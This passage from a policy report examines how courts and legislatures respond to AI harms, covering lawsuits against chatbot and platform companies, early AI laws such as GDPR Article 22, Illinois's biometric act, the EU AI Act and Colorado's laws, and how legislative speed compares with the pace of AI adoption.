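| Garcia | February 2024 | May 2025: 1 year 3 months | California law on companion chatbots, January 2026: 1 year 10 months |
| Raine | April 2025 | None by August 2026: 1 year 4 months so far | The same California law: 9 months |
| K.G.M. | From about 2015 | October 2023: about 8 years | Australian ban on social media accounts for under-16s, December 2025: about 10 years |

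Courts were ahead of legislatures by only three months in Moffatt's case and seven in Garcia's, and a legislature was ahead in two of the other three. This comparison makes legislatures look faster than they are, because it matches each court with a place that acted early, and most places still have no such law. Utah's statute, for example, would not have helped a Canadian passenger like Moffatt. Statutes also usually apply only to later conduct, so California's law cannot compensate Garcia or the Raines.

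These figures also don't measure legal lag the way it was measured for earlier platform and gig-work regulation, because they start with one person's injury and not with the spread of the practice. Mobley and K.G.M. waited longest, partly because their harm accumulated over years and neither could date it to a single day.

### What courts can do without a statute

One injured person and a lawyer are enough to start a lawsuit. Moffatt needed no political support for a claim worth less than C$1,000, and companies whose lobbying stalls a bill cannot stop a judge from hearing a case. People without money can also sue if the likely award is large enough for a lawyer to work for a share of it.

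A plaintiff can also force a company to hand over evidence before trial, a process called discovery. In July 2025 Judge Lin ordered Workday to supply a list of customers that had switched on certain AI features, so that the court could identify affected applicants. Regulators rarely have such a list. Even without new reporting rules, discovery can reveal the kind of facts that Brooksley Born lacked in the dispute over swaps.

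Judges can fit an order to one situation. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her lawyer said this took less than one business day. A legislature could not have written a rule for this one case, and the order did not restrict other users.

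Lawsuits can produce broad rules as well. On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with most American states in a case over harm to teenagers. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the settlement at $17.1 billion, while other reports put it at about $18 billion. Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. It can withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube make similar agreements, according to *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* (Morris). That condition addresses a weakness of lawsuits, which bind only the defendant, whereas a statute would have bound all the platforms from the start. If Meta alone limits teenagers' screen time, they may spend more time on TikTok instead.

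Critics object that such settlements amount to legislation by a few state lawyers and one company, without a vote. Companies also learn the rule only after they have acted, as Buick did in 1916 when a court held that it had owed MacPherson a duty of care in 1910. The usual reply is that the duty of care was old and only its application was new. Applying an old duty in a new way is fairer to a defendant whose product was obviously dangerous than to one whose product nobody yet understood.

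### Cases that end without an answer

Most lawsuits end before they produce a rule. Because Garcia settled, Judge Conway's ruling that the app was a product remains a trial court decision, which other judges may ignore. No appeals court considered whether a chatbot's words are protected speech.

The second Los Angeles social media trial ended in settlements before the jury heard any evidence. TikTok and YouTube settled with the two teenage plaintiffs before the trial began. Meta settled with one days before the trial and with the other after jury selection had started, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap, the only defendant left, settled the following Monday, so its chief executive did not have to testify, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. In an earlier case, the plaintiff settled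 with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then dropped the claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026).

Marc Galanter, an American law professor, explained in 1974 why this pattern favours large defendants. A company that expects thousands of cases can settle those it would probably lose and fight those likely to produce a helpful precedent. An individual plaintiff has one case and will usually take the money. The published law then comes to reflect the company's stronger cases.

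Arbitration clauses keep other disputes out of court. Many companies' terms of service, including OpenAI's for American users, send disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision sets no precedent. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court let companies use these clauses to block class actions, which matters most to people whose losses are too small to pursue alone. Children can often void contracts they agreed to, and the clauses do not bind state attorneys general.

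The defendants also have legal defences that could end many cases at once. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post, so the social media plaintiffs attack the design of the apps instead of the posts. A chatbot writes its own answers, so Section 230 fits it less well, and OpenAI has relied on other arguments. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). In suits over a Canadian mass shooting, it argued that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a dangerous patient (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026). California's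 highest court created that duty through common law in 1976, so the judge will have to decide whether to extend the common law again.

Different courts may answer these questions differently. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over its claims that its products were safe, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. In California, the federal judge in a suit over a murder-suicide refused to wait for the coordinated state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courts can learn from each other's differing rulings, but until a higher court settles a point, a developer may have to follow several different rulings on it.

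### Does liability change what insured companies do?

Lawsuits compensate people after they have been harmed, and they prevent harm only if companies change their behaviour to avoid paying. Insurance can weaken that incentive. Suppose an AI developer expects to pay $10 million a year in claims, and a safety measure costing $3 million a year would halve them. Without insurance, the developer saves $2 million a year by buying the measure. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it would pay $3 million for the measure and the insurer would keep the $5 million saved. The developer will then buy the measure only if the insurer checks for it and cuts the premium by more than $3 million.

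Insurers have sometimes done such checking well, as when American boiler insurers began inspecting their customers' boilers in the 1860s. At the workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, sceptics pointed to cybersecurity, where insurance does not seem to have led companies to improve their defences much. Cyber and AI risks both change quickly, and past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Others were more optimistic that liability rules adapted from employment and corporate law would give private companies adequate incentives. Insurers have begun to sell policies written for AI, but nobody yet knows whether they will collect enough data to price these policies well.

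Some insurers have instead excluded generative AI from ordinary business policies. That restores the incentive to prevent harm for a company that can pay its own damages, but a start-up that one large verdict would bankrupt has less to lose, and its victims may get nothing.

Even uninsured companies may treat damages as a running cost. Meta's settlement with the states, spread over ten years, costs less each year than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue, which was about $200 billion. The individual cases could cost more. Morris cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Meta paid the two Los Angeles teenagers a total of $7 million. About 9,800 cases are pending against the four large platforms, some 2,000 of them from school districts. If Meta paid the same average of $3.5 million in each of the other 7,800, the total would exceed $27 billion. Many of those claims are probably weaker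 or do not involve Meta, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### Statutes that follow lawsuits or end them

Lawsuits can speed up legislation by turning a general worry into a named person's story. Megan Garcia supported the bill that became California's companion chatbot law, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, less than a year after she sued. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to regularly remind users they know are children that the chatbot is not human. It also lets injured people sue. California's AB5 also followed a lawsuit, and wrote the employment test from the Dynamex decision into statute.

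Legislatures also cut off litigation. In May 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded by enacting Section 230 in February 1996. American cities began suing gun makers in 1998 over the cost of shootings, and in 2005 Congress barred most such suits. California's Proposition 22 removed the rule that the state had sued Uber and Lyft to enforce.

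These episodes complicate the claim that legislatures are too slow to keep up with technology. Congress acted within months when a new industry and its supporters wanted a liability shield, which many people credit with making the modern internet possible. But the statute's broad wording then protected far larger platforms for decades, so plaintiffs such as K.G.M. had to find a way around it.

A statute can also settle a question that courts would take years to answer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly counts software as a product, so European courts will not need to repeat the argument in Garcia's case for products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

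### Harm without a plaintiff

A court can act only if someone brings a legal claim, and usually only if the alleged wrong harmed that person. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court let only 1,853 claim damages in federal court for the false alerts. The company had not sent the others' reports to any business, so the Court held that the error had not concretely harmed them.

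A gradual transfer of decisions to machines may produce even less to sue over. Suppose the insurance office's 40 reviewers wrongly refused 1,200 of 60,000 claims each year, and the software that replaced them wrongly refuses 600. Those 600 people can sue, and if they win they get their money. Nobody else has grounds to sue, because the office dismissed its reviewers lawfully and the other 59,400 claimants received correct decisions. Those claimants did lose the involvement of a person who could be persuaded, or who might notice that the policy itself was unfair, but no court awards damages for that.

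Negligence law could even speed up the transfer. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a proposal to treat an AI system as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than people and machines together do in the same activity. If half of all offices used the software and half kept reviewers, the combined rate of wrong refusals would be 1.5 per cent, and the software would pass with its rate of 1 per cent. Lawyers could then use the same figures against an office that still relied on people, whose rate is 2 per cent. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that once machines diagnose better than doctors, the fear of malpractice suits will push hospitals to rely on the machines, and doctors may then lose the skill to check the results. Hand's reasoning about radios would support such a suit, because a hospital could no longer excuse itself by showing that other hospitals also left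 diagnosis to people.

Attorneys general can sue without an injured client, and their suits against OpenAI come closer to addressing wider concerns. Iowa's complaint includes a separate claim over how the company tests autonomous agents. But an attorney general must still show that a company broke a law, such as one against deceiving consumers. A company that accurately tells its customers that software makes all its decisions has not deceived them about that. Lawsuits are even less effective when a government delegates decisions to software, because officials and agencies often have immunity from claims for damages.

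## Early AI laws and what became of them

Lawmakers sometimes regulate a technology before it causes harm. France restricted decisions made by computer in 1978, Illinois regulated face and fingerprint scans before Facebook started recognising faces in its users' photographs, and the European Commission proposed a general AI law 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. But some of these laws went unenforced, and others lost much of their content before they applied.

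### The French rule of 1978

In March 1974 *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on every citizen through a single identification number. The outcry led to a commission of inquiry and, on 6 January 1978, to a law on data processing and civil liberties. For decisions that involved judging a person's behaviour, Article 2 barred courts from relying on an automated profile at all and barred public authorities and private firms from relying on one alone. Article 3 let people find out and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

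The rule did not specify a technology, so it covered a mainframe that scored loan applicants in 1980 and would cover a language model doing the same job today. The EU put a similar limit into its 1995 Data Protection Directive and then into Article 22 of the GDPR, which was the basis for the Dutch fine on Uber. China's 2021 personal information law also lets people refuse decisions that seriously affect them if software alone made them.

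For most of that time the rule had little effect, largely because the EU versions covered only decisions based "solely" on software, and a token human review was often enough to avoid them. Two companies could also divide the work so that neither seemed responsible. In one case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

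On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, splitting the work between the scoring company and the lender would leave a gap in people's protection. The ruling could also apply to the maker of a hiring tool whose rankings employers routinely follow, although the court did not explain how much reliance counts as strong. In February 2025, in a case about a customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data.

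Lawmakers have since loosened the rule against fully automated decisions. France has allowed public authorities to automate many individual decisions since 2018, though its Constitutional Council ruled that they may not rely solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules without their control. In 2025 Britain replaced its version of the GDPR's Article 22 with one that permits most automated decisions, provided people can contest them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for firms to automate decisions needed for a contract. The French ban on court judgments based on automated profiles is still in place.

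### Illinois and biometric data

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in October 2008, after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint. Customers had no say over who would get their prints. The act requires a company to inform people and get their written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of the face or hand. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional.

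Facebook launched a feature that suggested names for faces in photographs in December 2010, two years after the act passed. Users sued in 2015, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. That November, Facebook announced that it would shut down the system, which more than a third of its daily users had switched on, and delete the face data of over a billion people. Clearview AI, which had built a face database from billions of online pictures, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to most private companies in the United States.

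Texas passed a similar biometric law in 2009 but allowed only its attorney general to enforce it. The state brought its first case 13 years later, in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, and settled it for $1.4 billion in 2024. Illinois residents, by contrast, were filing suits by 2015 and won their first class settlement, from a chain of tanning salons, in December 2016.

Private lawsuits also produced absurd results. In a case over fingerprint scanners that the hamburger chain White Castle used for its staff, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in February 2023 that a company commits a new violation at every scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe 9,500 employees more than $17 billion. Eighteen months later, in August 2024, the legislature corrected the mistake by limiting each person to one recovery, and it kept the consent requirement. Under that limit, White Castle would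 have owed about $9.5 million for collecting the prints if it had merely been negligent.

### New York City's hiring law

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to deal with bias in software that ranks or rejects job applicants. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice.

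The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 40 of every 100 white applicants and 24 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a figure of 0.6 has complied and may keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination suit under other laws.

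In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover only tools that effectively outweigh every other factor in the decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and if it decides the tool is not, it does not have to tell anyone.

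The city mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years, according to a state audit published in December 2025. City staff reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. Few applicants can complain about software if they do not know it rejected them. The court-ordered disclosure in the Workday case accomplished more.

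### China's rules for generative AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, just over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final version took effect on 15 August. Providers must respect intellectual property when they train models, protect users' personal information, and avoid content that the state forbids. Services able to influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

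China's internet regulator could write rules for generative AI quickly because it had related rules to build on and did not need a parliamentary vote. It had finished a regulation on synthetic images, audio and text in November 2022, days before ChatGPT appeared. It loosened the generative AI rules after publishing a draft, which suggests that consultation mattered. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no provider could guarantee, while the final rules require only effective measures to improve accuracy. The regulator also exempted firms that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

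Enforcement began almost immediately because companies needed approval before opening a chatbot to the public. Baidu and several rivals launched theirs on 31 August 2023, and 302 services had registered by the end of 2024. The rules remain in force, but they mainly control what chatbots tell the public. They largely do not apply to an insurer that uses a model internally to decide claims, so they do little to limit the delegation of decisions to AI.

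### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and modelled it on product safety law, under which the maker of a lift or a toy has to show that the product is safe before selling it. The draft banned a few practices, such as government scoring of citizens by their social behaviour. It classed other uses as high-risk, including hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, access to public benefits and policing. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and design the systems so that a person could oversee them. Businesses using the systems would have lighter duties.

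The EU's 2021 draft AI Act depended on knowing what a system was for. A company selling software to screen CVs would know its product was high-risk, but ChatGPT had no single purpose. An employer could paste in 200 CVs and ask for the best ten, and the draft did not make clear whether OpenAI then had any duties.

EU governments agreed their position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. They had already discussed general-purpose AI, but left the details to the Commission. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the models underlying such systems. That November France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, worried that they would hold back European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law in June 2024.

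The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. All providers of these models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also prepare technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks found, and report serious incidents. An employer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's duties for that use.

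ChatGPT was released while the EU's AI Act was still a bill, so legislators could change it without repealing anything. This was mostly luck, and it depended on the EU being slow. If legislators had finished the Act in 2022, as they did the Digital Markets Act, it would have had no workable rules for the AI systems that most people were about to start using.

The Act's duties were to start in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, and the Commission could fine model providers from August 2026. The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, or 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices.

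The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify what engineers should test. Technical standards were meant to supply such details, and firms that followed them would be presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing them. Many governments had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay that November as part of a package meant to reduce costs for business.

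The European Commission proposed that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start once it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. The European Parliament and member state governments preferred fixed dates. Their amending regulation of July 2026 moved the duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will come under pressure for another postponement.

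The delay affects the rules that bear most directly on delegation. Until December 2027, the Act will not require employers or banks to have a trained person with the authority to overrule high-risk software, and many systems sold before then will remain exempt afterwards. The new date is six years and seven months after the Commission proposed the Act.

Legislators added the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models later than its high-risk rules, but the general-purpose rules began to apply much sooner, two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. They bind a small number of developers and are enforced by the European Commission alone, which used a voluntary code of practice written with industry and outside experts in place of formal standards. The high-risk rules cover thousands of firms across many industries and rely on authorities in 27 countries.

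### Colorado's two AI laws

Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in May 2024, modelling it partly on the EU's AI law, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). The law required companies that made or used high-risk AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used such AI also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and report discrimination to the state's attorney general within 90 days. These duties were to start on 1 February 2026.

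Colorado lawmakers had been trying to revise the state's 2024 AI law since Governor Jared Polis signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Polis worried about its cost to businesses and local governments. He called a special session in August 2025, but legislators could agree only to delay the law until 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI law. Two weeks later the US Justice Department asked to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it on 9 May. The Senate voted 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 law never applied.

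Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements Colorado dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk programme, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. A company that had spent two years preparing for them had partly wasted its money. The new law focuses on individual decisions. From 1 January 2027, a business must tell people when software will materially influence a decision about their job, loan, home, insurance or health care. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain the software's role. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to change the outcome and does not simply defer to the software. The business has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

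This law is closer to the French law of 1978 than to the EU AI Act, because it gives people a right to contest a decision and no longer requires companies to examine their systems in advance. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such software and does not let individuals sue. A person refused a loan will also not know whether the same software treats a whole neighbourhood unfairly, which an annual assessment might have shown.

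It is also unclear when the new law will take effect in practice. Under a court order that both sides requested, the attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs before the judge rules on xAI's request to block enforcement, or within 14 days after the ruling, even if the state wins. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the attorney general finishes the detailed rules, which were still in draft in late October 2026.

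California's new rules on automated decisions begin on the same day as Colorado's law but cover less software. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California covers a system only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement, whereas Colorado covers any system that is more than a trivial factor in the outcome. An employer in California can therefore avoid the rules by having a qualified person review the software's recommendation and decide, which keeps a person in the decision if the review is more than a formality. Colorado would still require that employer to notify applicants and offer them a second review.

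### Frontier models and federal pre-emption

State legislatures have also passed laws on harms that have not yet happened. California and New York regulate developers of frontier models, which they define as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report certain safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024 and signed the current law in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal information service, Illinois's legislature then passed a bill that adds independent audits of whether developers follow their plans, and the bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026.

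Congress and the Trump administration have tried to stop or limit state laws on AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium would have lasted slightly longer than the restrictions on regulating swaps that Congress imposed in 2000.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some funds from states that have them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but according to Mondaq it can discourage states from acting. The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado is an example, although the legislature had already wanted to change the state's AI law for two years. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, published a milder draft bill. It would adopt the states' approach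 to frontier models nationally and suspend certain state laws on AI development for three years, but leave most of the others in place.

### Does early law age badly?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that general law is preferable to new technology statutes. He says lawmakers cannot gather the knowledge they would need, because much of it is spread among millions of people and emerges only as they try things out. Lawmakers therefore turn for advice to the dominant companies, which favour rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Laws are also hard to repeal. Dickinson sees the pacing problem as a reason for legislatures to hold back, since a rule may be out of date before it applies.

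One of his examples is California's privacy law of 2018. The legislature rushed it through to head off a stricter ballot measure that a property developer had financed, and lobbyists softened its wording. In its own assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The social network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required platforms to verify users' ages, while its much larger competitors stayed.

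Dickinson's example of a law that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers who broke into government computers. In 1996 Congress extended the act to practically any computer connected to the internet. The act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and lawyers could argue that an employee who checked personal email at work had done so. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

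*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that computing thresholds become outdated quickly, because a limit chosen to catch only the largest models will catch ordinary ones a few years later. The EU's threshold supports this argument. Only a few models had passed 10²⁵ operations when negotiators agreed on that figure, and Epoch AI counted more than 30 by 2025. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new act of Parliament, which reduces the problem if it does so in time.

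If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want them to add a sunset clause, which ends a law unless they renew it, or a sunrise clause, which delays a law until the authorities can enforce it. The Commission's proposal to start the high-risk duties only when standards were ready was close to a sunrise clause. New York City would have benefited from one, because it began enforcing its hiring law without a way to find out who was breaking it.

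The evidence that early law entrenches the largest companies is mixed. A study of Google's app store by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect and the number of new apps fell by half. But the frontier laws put their heaviest duties on the richest developers, and the biggest payments under the Illinois law came from Facebook and Google. Dickinson also concedes that California's privacy law gave people meaningful new rights. The state's rules on automated decisions are now based on that law.

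Dickinson's argument is strongest against detailed rules about a particular technology and weakest against a principle like the French one of 1978. That principle is general and independent of any device, as Dickinson wants law to be, but a legislature wrote it. Judges would have been unlikely to develop it from negligence law, which compensates people for injuries and does not entitle anyone to a human decision. General wording has its own dangers, however, as when a vague phrase in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act let prosecutors decide whom to charge.

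Dickinson's preferred order, with new products first and restrictions after proven harm, also assumes that a society can still restrict a practice by then, which Collingridge doubted. However, the French principle may have lasted partly because it was easy to avoid. Firms had little reason to fight a rule they could satisfy by putting an employee's name on the computer's decision.

### What being early achieved

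The table leaves out the frontier laws, which are too recent to judge.

| Law | Enacted | Duties apply | First enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French rule, now GDPR Article 22 | 1978, GDPR in 2016 | May 2018 for the GDPR | June 2021: Italy fines the delivery company Foodinho | Held, but rarely enforced and since loosened |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 1986 | 1986 | 1989: indictment of the author of an early internet worm | Wrong target: reached far beyond hackers until 2021 |
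| Illinois biometric law | October 2008 | October 2008 | December 2016: first class settlement | Held, with damages limited in 2024 |
| New York City hiring law | December 2021 | July 2023 | No penalty reported by mid-2025 | Unenforced |
| China's generative AI rules | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023: approval required before launch | Held |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2025 | Fines possible since August 2026 | Missing from the 2021 draft, added in time |
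| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | June 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | None possible yet | Delayed |
| Colorado AI law | May 2024, replaced May 2026 | January 2027 | Suspended by court order | Delayed, then cut back |

Passing a law early does not guarantee quick enforcement. Illinois had its rule in place before Facebook started scanning faces, yet the legal lag for that feature was more than ten years. Enforcement was fastest where a company needed permission before launch, as in China, and slowest where it depended on an authority that could not detect violations or did not look for them, as in New York City and Texas.

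The Illinois law reversed a practice that had already spread to hundreds of millions of people, which laws passed after the fact seldom do. Facebook could not argue that it had relied on the absence of a rule, because the law predated the feature. The plaintiffs did not need a new majority in the legislature, because it was the companies that needed the law changed. Similarly, judges in 2023 only had to interpret the existing text of Article 22 to bring credit scores under it.

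Acting early helped less with the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's first AI law. Businesses had years to organise against them before any applicant or borrower had benefited, so opponents could point to definite costs while supporters could only predict benefits. An early law with a distant starting date can be easy to weaken because, unlike an entrenched practice, it has nobody depending on it yet.

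None of these laws limits how many decisions a society may hand over to machines. A bank could comply with Article 22 and Colorado's new law, offer a review to every customer who asked, and still let software decide almost every loan.

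## How fast legislatures move and how fast AI could change society

A law limiting how many decisions people may hand to machines would achieve little if it took effect after they had handed over most of them. Whether it took effect in time would depend on how quickly the legislature acted and how quickly AI spread. The legislature's speed is much easier to measure.

### Ordinary laws and rules

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure (OLP), the Commission proposes a law, and Parliament and the Council amend it until they agree. In the 2019–2024 term, laws agreed at first reading took 17 months on average and those agreed at second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). The service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that first-reading agreements made up 86 per cent of the total, so the overall average was about 20 months.

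The Digital Markets Act took 21 months, close to that average. The more contested Platform Work Directive and AI Act took 34 and 38 months. These figures exclude the time between adoption and application. If that time is included, the AI Act's high-risk rules will have taken six years and seven months.

In the United States, federal agencies write most of the detailed rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one to nearly 14. In another audit, GAO found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and up to 19.

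Advocacy groups disagree about whether American rulemaking is slow in general. Public Citizen, which wants stronger regulation, calculates in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* that economically significant rules take 2.4 years on average, and that those of 2016 took 3.8 years. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months and blames the long delays on particular agencies. It also reports that four workplace safety rules took an average of ten years, and says the safety agency moves slowly because it expects industry to fight. A limit on delegating decisions to AI would meet resistance from industries that were saving money by it, so it would probably be slow too.

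### Laws passed in days

Legislatures can also move fast. On 20 September 2008, five days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for power to buy up to $700 billion of troubled assets. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September. Share prices plunged that day, and many members later changed their votes. President Bush signed the law on 3 October, 13 days after the request.

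In March 2020, Congress passed a pandemic relief package of about $2.2 trillion eight days after the first version reached the Senate. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, and the EU took 17 days to release unspent regional funds. The European Parliament counted 51 urgent and simplified procedures between the 2019 election and the end of 2021. These procedures helped bring the average time for a first-reading agreement down to 12 months, even though the pandemic stopped negotiations between the EU institutions for two months.

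Nobody could dispute the date of these emergencies or the harm they caused. Officials sometimes had a draft ready. The British government, for example, adapted a bill it had written for an influenza pandemic. The laws also gave officials wide discretion. Within two weeks of getting power to buy troubled assets, the US Treasury decided to buy shares in the banks instead.

Most of the emergency laws also paid people, which made the laws easier to pass. Congress took 13 days to rescue the banks, but it took 22 months from Lehman's bankruptcy to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which imposed duties on banks.

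Lockdowns are an exception, because they closed profitable businesses overnight. However, England's lockdown needed no new statute. The health secretary made the rules on 26 March 2020 under a 1984 public health act, and the House of Commons did not debate them until May.

### Capability and adoption

How fast AI is advancing depends heavily on the measure used. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and several 2026 estimates put the recent doubling time nearer four months. By May 2026 the strongest model METR had tested reached at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its own tests unreliable.

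People who build AI have also delegated much of their work to it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that engineers at some leading companies say current AI systems write a significant majority of the code for the next ones. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, announced in December 2025 that the agent had written all of his contributions to it over the previous 30 days.

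Other firms are adopting AI much more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI in a US Census Bureau survey rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Using AI at all is also a much smaller step than letting it make decisions.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, argues that once AI systems can do research, research effort will grow far faster than it could by training scientists. The world could then see a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, the 12 years between the CFTC's questions about swaps and the Dodd-Frank Act would contain as much technological change as 120 years do now.

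In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because turning models into products and reorganising workplaces around them is slower than improving the models. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, users also need evidence that a system is safe, and regulators often require it.

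The disagreement is about how quickly a new capability becomes an ordinary practice. So far the Census figures fit the slow view better. But the constraints on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weak where a firm needs nobody's permission and its mistakes harm other people. In hiring, for example, Workday's customers had used its software to reject more than a billion applications before any court ruled on it.

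### Illustration: how much a late law would find delegated

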